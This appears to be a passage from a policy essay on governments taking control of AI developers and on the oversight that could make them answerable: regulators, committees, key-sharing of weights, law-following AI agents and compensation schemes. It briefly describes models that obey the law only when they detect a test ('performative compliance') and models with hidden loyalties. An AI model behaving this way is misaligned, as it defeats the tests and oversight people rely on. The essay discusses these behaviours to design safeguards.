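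Courts in the two countries are now working against each other. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. In August the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia has sued in Amsterdam for $2 billion, accusing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects all the allegations, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

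On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia, with penalties of up to €300 million. The court-appointed officials may now look for investors to buy part of Nexperia, perhaps a majority. Wingtech calls their proposals expropriation, which the officials deny. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

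Wingtech has had far more chance to argue its case than a Chinese company has when party officials give it instructions. But it has lacked effective control of Nexperia for more than a year, and the court has not yet made a final finding of mismanagement. Even when judges act independently and explain their reasons, a temporary intervention can do lasting damage to an owner who may turn out to have done little wrong.

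An AI developer could split in a similar way. If it kept a copy of its weights in a foreign data centre, local staff or officials might refuse to return the copy after a takeover. A domestic court could order its return but might be unable to enforce the order, leaving the other country with the model.

### State money in India and the Gulf

Investment without operating control changes much less. In 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large language model for Indian languages, and promised it access to about 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Kalash mentions reports that the government might take a small stake in return for its support. Sarvam's managers would still decide how to train their models and whom to hire, and private investors could still object to those decisions.

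A small government stake would not make Sarvam as accountable to the public as a state company. India's national auditor oversees the accounts of companies in which the government owns at least 51 percent. The Right to Information Act applies more widely, to bodies that the government controls or substantially finances. But in *Thalappalam Service Cooperative Bank v. State of Kerala* (2013), India's Supreme Court held that subsidies and grants count as substantial financing only if the organisation would struggle to exist without them. If Sarvam could not train its models without publicly funded computers, a citizen might have a reasonable argument for access to its records, based more on the computers than on the government's shares.

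The government might gain more influence by supplying the chips than by owning the stake, since it could decline to renew Sarvam's access. Kalash wants governments to hold such shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights, so that the ministry that buys or regulates AI is not also the shareholder. That would limit the conflict of interest, but the ministry could still decide who gets computing power.

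Gulf states have invested in American developers through their sovereign wealth funds. Qatar's fund, for example, took part in Anthropic's fundraising in September 2025. American courts and regulators kept the same powers over the company, while the fund's managers answer to Qatar's ruler. The investment gave ordinary Qataris at most a financial interest in Anthropic and no way to question the company.

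### What V-Dem measures

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg tries to measure how far a country's institutions restrain its leaders. Its index of legislative constraints covers whether a legislature and other watchdogs would question and investigate the executive. Its index of judicial constraints covers whether courts are independent and whether the executive obeys them and respects the constitution. Both indices run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for stronger constraints.

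The scores come mostly from the judgments of academics and other specialists. The V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* explains that usually at least five of them assess each question separately. The table gives scores for the United States from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The earlier scores predate Trump's return to office in January 2025.

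| Measure | Scale | Earlier score | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints | 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Likelihood that Congress would investigate wrongdoing | 0 to 4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood that other watchdogs would investigate it | 0 to 4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

China and Saudi Arabia are among the lowest-scoring countries on V-Dem's broader index of liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues classify India as an autocracy, though it holds competitive elections, while V-Dem has long rated the Netherlands as a liberal democracy. This ranking fits what happened to the companies. Wingtech could contest its loss of control in a Dutch court, while Didi accepted its fine in China.

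Expert judgments can be wrong in ways that averaging does not fix. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show much less global democratic decline than expert surveys do. They suggested that gloomy news coverage might influence the experts. This does not explain away the American fall, because public events contributed to it. For example, Trump dismissed inspectors general at at least 17 agencies, and his administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved.

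Because even accurate scores describe a government's general conduct, they could not predict how well anyone would oversee a secret AI project. Nord and colleagues report that the 2025 score for legislative constraints was the lowest in more than 100 years, so Congress must have scored higher in 1944, when only seven of its members had received official briefings on the atomic bomb. The judicial score was the lowest since 1900, so American courts scored higher in 1953, when the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report that no judge had read. Strong institutions failed to check these activities because they knew too little about them.

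In 2026, after the fall in the scores, a federal judge still examined the Pentagon's emails and ruled against its treatment of Anthropic. Courts can therefore check the government even when the national score is low, and a high score does not guarantee that a court or committee will ever see a classified programme.

### When institutions weaken after a takeover

A government takeover of an AI company could last for decades, possibly longer than the institutions that made it seem safe. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index in a single year, though V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the second figure. Of the 25,464 yearly scores in V-Dem's records since 1789, only 36 followed a larger drop. A similar decline took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India. The largest drop was in the Netherlands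 in 1940, when Germany invaded, so the strength of Dutch courts in 1939 would have been a very poor guide to who would control a Dutch state company a year later.

A Congress that approved a takeover of an AI developer in 2024 might reasonably have relied on inspectors general to oversee it. Within months, the president could have replaced the inspector responsible for the developer. A federal judge later ruled that Trump had broken the law when he dismissed eight inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them.

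Institutions can also recover. Nord and colleagues describe how Poland reversed part of its decline after its 2023 election, as Brazil did after its 2022 election. The incoming Democratic Congress will probably investigate the Trump administration more than the last Congress did. Supporters and opponents of a takeover would therefore both be mistaken to treat the 2025 scores as permanent.

Private ownership does not guarantee a company protection from a government that nobody can restrain, as China's treatment of Didi shows. But a private company can at least try to refuse its demands, as Anthropic did. A country that regretted taking over an AI developer could sell it while the country's courts and legislature were still strong. If those institutions had already weakened, the leaders who benefited from the takeover would have little reason to give up the developer.

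## Institutions that could make a government developer answerable

Congress could limit the new government developer in the same law that authorizes a takeover. Congress would have the most bargaining power then, because the president would still need its votes. Governments have already tried many of the safeguards it could use, and officials have found ways around several of them.

### The most detailed plan

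Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists to work out how a centralised American project could avoid a catastrophe. She recommends seven features:

1. **Fast reporting.** Technical teams report at regular intervals, each time the computing power behind their models grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a danger list. Urgent warnings go straight to the president and others, as in the government's CRITIC system for intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
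2. **Pauses.** Any technical employee can have a training run stopped, but longer stops need the agreement of more senior people. The president can also order a stop.
3. **An expert board.** Civilians who understand catastrophic AI risks decide whether training and internal use may go ahead.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks the project's safety work, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
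5. **Crisis planning.** A division separate from the developers follows foreign progress and plans for emergencies, including a coup by people inside the project.
6. **Verification research.** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The project caps how far AI may speed up its work, because development that moves 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of human review.

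The board would have the most power. Technical teams would have to give it a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) before and after the first stage of training, before the project used the model internally, and before the model gained access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely, because nobody yet knows how to make a watertight case for models much more capable than today's.

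She wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, has weaker powers. The Energy Department must give the safety board's staff access to the plants and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them.

Almost everyone who would receive the project's reports works for the project or the president. Congress would learn about the project mostly from an inspector general, who would report to it twice a year. The plan has no committee of legislators, no way for outsiders to appeal, no compensation for people the project harms and no end date for the project. The board approves training and internal use, but not public release. It judges only whether a model is technically safe and leaves strategic uses to other officials, so a model that worked as intended could pass every checkpoint even if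 it helped a president spy on his opponents.

Hastings-Woodhouse states that the concentration of power is beyond the scope of her report, so a Congress that adopted only her seven features might make the project safer without making it much more answerable to anyone outside the executive branch.

### Judges from outside the project

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because an operator that regulates itself tends to be lenient with itself. An AI regulator would need its own staff and budget, and the power to stop training as well as releases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a version of this for private companies, called release gate regulation. Officials would authorise a risky model only after independent tests, and could demand more tests or safeguards first. Congress could apply the same rule to a government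 laboratory.

In nuclear power, one US federal body already regulates another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors, and in 2020 proposed to fine the authority about $900,000 over violations at its Watts Bar plant. A president could still disable an AI regulator by dismissing its members or leaving their seats empty.

Congress's intelligence committees show that a legislative committee with cleared staff can find out a great deal, but slowly. In 2009 the Senate committee began to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA gave the committee's staff more than six million pages of records, but CIA employees also secretly searched the computer drive the staff were using. The agency's inspector general confirmed the search in 2014, and a CIA review board recommended disciplining nobody for it. The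 committee still published a summary of its findings, but more than five years after it began investigating a programme that had already ended.

A committee for AI would have to keep up with a project that was still running. It would need engineers who could read training records and test models. Congress could also fund the project for only a few months at a time, so that officials who withheld a document would put the next payment at risk. Members should rotate, because the old atomic energy committee became an advocate for the agency it supervised. The minority party would need its own right to demand records, because a chairman loyal to the president could choose not to ask for anything.

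Legislators and regulators would still depend on what the project showed them, so outsiders need to test the models too. METR, an independent research organisation, has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but at the companies' invitation. For secret work, the closest precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances that has advised the US government since 1960. In 2006 it concluded that the plutonium in most types of nuclear weapon would last at least a century, which weakened the case for a large new factory. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, and the group survived only because the Energy Department's weapons agency took it on. Congress could better protect evaluators of an AI project by setting their funding in law and letting them report directly to the committee.

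None of these people will know where to look unless an insider tells them. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions as a model. When an employee objects, three people review the objection, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal against their answer. A representative can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous.

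The law protects many government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Where Congress put the project would matter even more, because the contractor law and the main whistleblower statute for federal employees both exclude the intelligence agencies, whose staff have other, generally weaker protections. Enforcement can also fail. The board that hears federal employees' retaliation appeals had too few members to issue final decisions from January 2017 to March 2022.

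### Sharing the keys

Shared control over a model's weights would make it harder for the operator to ignore a regulator's order, because the operator could not run a new model without other people's help. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes dividing the key to each model's encrypted weights among nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Any six could unlock the model together.

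Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The secret key is a number, *s*, and a computer hides it in a formula with five other numbers chosen at random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each country receives one point on this curve. Six points are enough to work out the formula and therefore *s*, the curve's value where x is zero. For every possible value of *s*, there is a curve that passes through the same five points, so five countries that colluded would learn nothing about *s*.

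The method protects weights only in storage, because running the model requires decrypting them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so American officials could wait until the other countries had helped to unlock a model and then seize the data centres. Forethought therefore proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use, but doubts that the United States would accept them. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

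Key-sharing works well where governments have little reason to seize the key, as with the master key that secures the internet's address system. Since 2010, engineers have needed at least three of seven keyholders to take part whenever they use it. Inside one country, the operator, the regulator and an outside custodian could each hold a share of a model's key, but a president who could replace them could soon collect enough shares. He would find it much harder to replace a foreign keyholder, such as the Dutch government.

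Control over a model's instructions also needs to be shared. Forethought would require a special vote on limits to the model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. These limits should prevent the model from being loyal to any one person or country. Publishing the specification would let outsiders compare it with what the model does, but a secret loyalty would not appear in the document, so auditors would also have to inspect the training.

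### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replaced many civil servants, the systems themselves might have to refuse some illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. An agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even if the president ordered it to. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

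Today's law places duties on people and organisations, so strictly speaking an AI agent cannot break it. O'Keefe and colleagues would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. They would leave statutes in ordinary language rather than translate them into computer code, because current models can already read and reason about laws in that form.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress fund the government's AI agents only if they have been shown to follow the law, by a test that Congress specifies. This condition is meant for situations in which lawsuits come too late or fail. In their example, agents at the tax agency pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of that decision. A victim would have little evidence to take to court, and government immunity might block the claim anyway.

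The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* includes the argument that the law should come before ethical values in AI training because, unlike moral principles, it has recognised sources, such as constitutions and court rulings, and an established way to settle disagreements.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the legal side of the framework could work. Spanish investment funds, for instance, can pay fines and face lawsuits in their own name without being legal persons. She doubts the technical side, because models may obey the law when they recognise a test and break it later. She calls this "performative compliance", and it would make Congress's funding test much less valuable. Her remedies include using tests that detect such changes in behaviour and continuing to monitor agents after they start work.

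She also argues that an agent that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit must make the kind of moral judgments that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. This seems too pessimistic. Judges also have to interpret the purpose of laws, and a ban on searching someone's computer without a warrant is still clearer than an instruction to be good. But laws written for people can miss harms that arise only at an AI system's speed or scale, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out. For example, it may be lawful for an official to read a citizen's public posts, and a perfectly law-abiding system would then help a government use millions of agents to read everyone's.

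A government could most easily defeat the idea by controlling what counts as the law. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that waterboarding was legal. An agent that treated such advice as final would have gone along with the waterboarding. Congress could require agents to follow court rulings over government lawyers' opinions, and to stop and ask a judge in serious cases where the law is unclear. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that opponents might challenge such a requirement as an intrusion on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

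Leading developers already instruct their agents to obey the law. But these developers want their agents to obey it, so their experience is little evidence of how well instructing agents to obey the law would work under a government that didn't want them to.

### Compensation and expiry dates

The people harmed by nuclear fallout lost in court and had to wait for Congress to compensate them. Two American vaccine programmes show how a compensation scheme can prevent this or fail to prevent it. Since 1988, people injured by common childhood vaccines have been able to claim compensation without proving fault. Specialist court officials presume that the vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear within a set time, and claimants can appeal to higher courts. A tax on each dose funds the programme, which also pays claimants' lawyers.

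Congress created a much weaker scheme for emergency products, including Covid-19 vaccines. Officials in the health department decide the claims, no court can review their decisions, and claimants pay for their own lawyers. By late 2025 the scheme had compensated only a few dozen of about 14,000 Covid-related claims. An AI fund would do better to copy the first programme. The fund would also need an investigator who could read classified records and tell victims that they had a claim, since some would otherwise never learn what had harmed them.

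An expiry date deals with powers that outlast the reason for them. In June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, part of the Patriot Act lapsed because the Senate could not agree to extend it. The next day, Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. An expiry date is much less useful if the president can extend the power without Congress. Presidents can renew a national emergency every year, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 46 years later.

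A law on government AI should therefore require Congress to vote again for a project to continue. It should also state what happens if the vote fails, for example that training stops and the weights stay locked. Otherwise, members might renew a bad project because they fear the confusion that would follow if it ended.

The date must also come early enough for the vote to matter. Forethought's plan would expire no more than five years after the project built AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that the first project to build AGI might quickly become powerful enough to rule the world. A vote five years later could then be meaningless. Belfield's plan has no expiry date, but participating governments would decide every year or two whether to pay for the next, larger stage. They would make most of those decisions while they could still stop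 the project.

### National, allied and international projects

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies. He compares it with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs and the United States stayed in charge. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The table groups the qualities on which he puts the three projects in the same order:

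| Qualities | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Little racing between rivals, peacefulness and low risk of misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

Belfield ranks a national project first for security because it could impose the strictest rules on staff and buildings. He ranks it last on three other qualities because rivals might see it as a threat and its own government could use it to undermine democracy. He thinks involving allies would make secret training runs and surprise attacks harder to arrange, since more people would know about them. He presents the rankings as a contribution to a debate, and they don't show how large the differences are.

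The allied project's ranking for misuse depends on allies having real influence. Yet Belfield expects the United States to consult them and then decide for itself, because it would not want to lose a vote. The allies' main power would be the threat to leave and take their money, researchers and parts of the chip supply chain with them. That threat would be strongest at the start. Once the project had trained a powerful model on American soil under American guards, an ally that left might lose access to the model while the United States kept it.

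Accountability is not one of the seven qualities. Belfield defines a legitimate project as one that people widely accept as fair and that shares its benefits broadly, and a project could meet both conditions without explaining its decisions to anyone. He calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts but does not specify how it would work.

Forethought would give allies votes, though only a few decisions would depend on them. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat began in 1964 under a temporary agreement that gave the American member 61 percent of the shares. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, limited any member to 40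 percent of the votes, so in that case the time limit on the first agreement helped to redistribute power.

In the AGI project, the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10 percent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including releases and limits on the model specification, would need two-thirds of the votes. According to the plan's summary, they would also need the agreement of six of the nine founders.

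The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the second condition, which could let the United States make every major decision alone. Companies may buy shares but not vote. If they bought the entire 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which would be enough. With the founders' condition, it would still need the support of five other countries.

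Even with that correction, the foreign governments would answer to their own voters, so they would have good reason to block a model that was secretly loyal to an American president but much less reason to object if he used the project to spy on Americans. The international plan therefore adds to domestic courts and committees but cannot replace them. Its author has also become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

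### A public fund without control

Any of these projects could earn enormous sums, and officials who want the money may neglect the risks. Kalash designed his separate public fund to hold small stakes in private companies, but a government could adapt it to a takeover. The fund would hold the state's shares while another agency ran the developer, so the managers' budget would not grow with sales. Kalash would avoid giving the fund board seats, or would fill any seats with independent people with a narrow financial duty.

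He would also forbid the state from favouring companies it partly owns, such as through exemptions from competition or liability law, preferential contracts and automatic rescues. Companies that received public help might have to leave safety documents with a third party, so the evidence would still be available if a developer failed. A fund like this removes a temptation, but it gives citizens no new way to question anyone, and Congress could still weaken the safety rules to protect the fund's income.

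### Releasing a model that can hack

Consider how these safeguards would handle a national project's new model that can break into the software of hospitals and power stations. Engineers could use the same model to find the flaws and repair them, so keeping it locked away would also have a cost. The decision might go through five steps:

1. The technical team reports the ability at once to the project's board, the regulator and the cleared committee in Congress.
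2. Outside evaluators test the model and its safeguards. Employees who dispute the project's account can send their objections to the regulator.
3. The operator proposes a particular kind of release and presents a safety case for it.
4. The regulator's five members vote. Three votes are enough to give selected software companies access that officials can withdraw. Opening the model to everyone takes four.
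5. The keyholders unlock the weights. The president may stop a release but may not order one.

The different majorities follow Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion of simple majorities for reversible decisions and larger ones for those that may be irreversible. The regulator would publish the votes, its reasons, any dissent and a summary of the tests. It would withhold the attack methods until engineers had fixed the flaws, but the committee would see everything.

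A software company that the regulator refused could appeal to a court because it would have lost something definite, but a hospital that feared an attack might fail in such an appeal because it could not prove that one was coming. Congress could appoint a public advocate with a security clearance to argue before the regulator for parties like the hospital. The secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside lawyers for a similar purpose since 2015.

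Officials might prefer to keep the model unreleased and let the NSA use it against foreign networks. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would probably have no say, because this would be a strategic use. The law should therefore treat handing the model to another agency as a release that needs the same votes, even if publication had to wait. It should also require the model to refuse to search Americans' computers without a warrant.

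The table compares this process with the other two structures.

| Structure | Who must agree to a public release | What the public learns | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project with the safeguards above | The operator, four of five regulators and enough keyholders | The votes, reasons, dissent and a summary of the tests | Staff, people with a definite loss and the public advocate |
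| Belfield's partnership | The US government, after it consults allies and companies | No fixed requirement, though he expects public debate in several countries | He calls for judicial oversight but does not specify who could bring a case |
| Forethought's international project | Governments with two-thirds of the votes and, in the summary, six of nine founders | No duty to publish | Nobody |

The national process looks best here partly because it includes safeguards that Belfield and Forethought could add to their own plans. It is also the easiest to dismantle, since one president and a compliant Congress could repeal all of it. Six governments would be harder to win over, but they might take too long to approve urgent repairs while criminals were using a similar model.

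Under any of the three structures, a bad release could harm a hospital outside the participating countries. Forethought proposes promising cooperating countries that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, but the draft treaty creates no court where they could enforce that promise.
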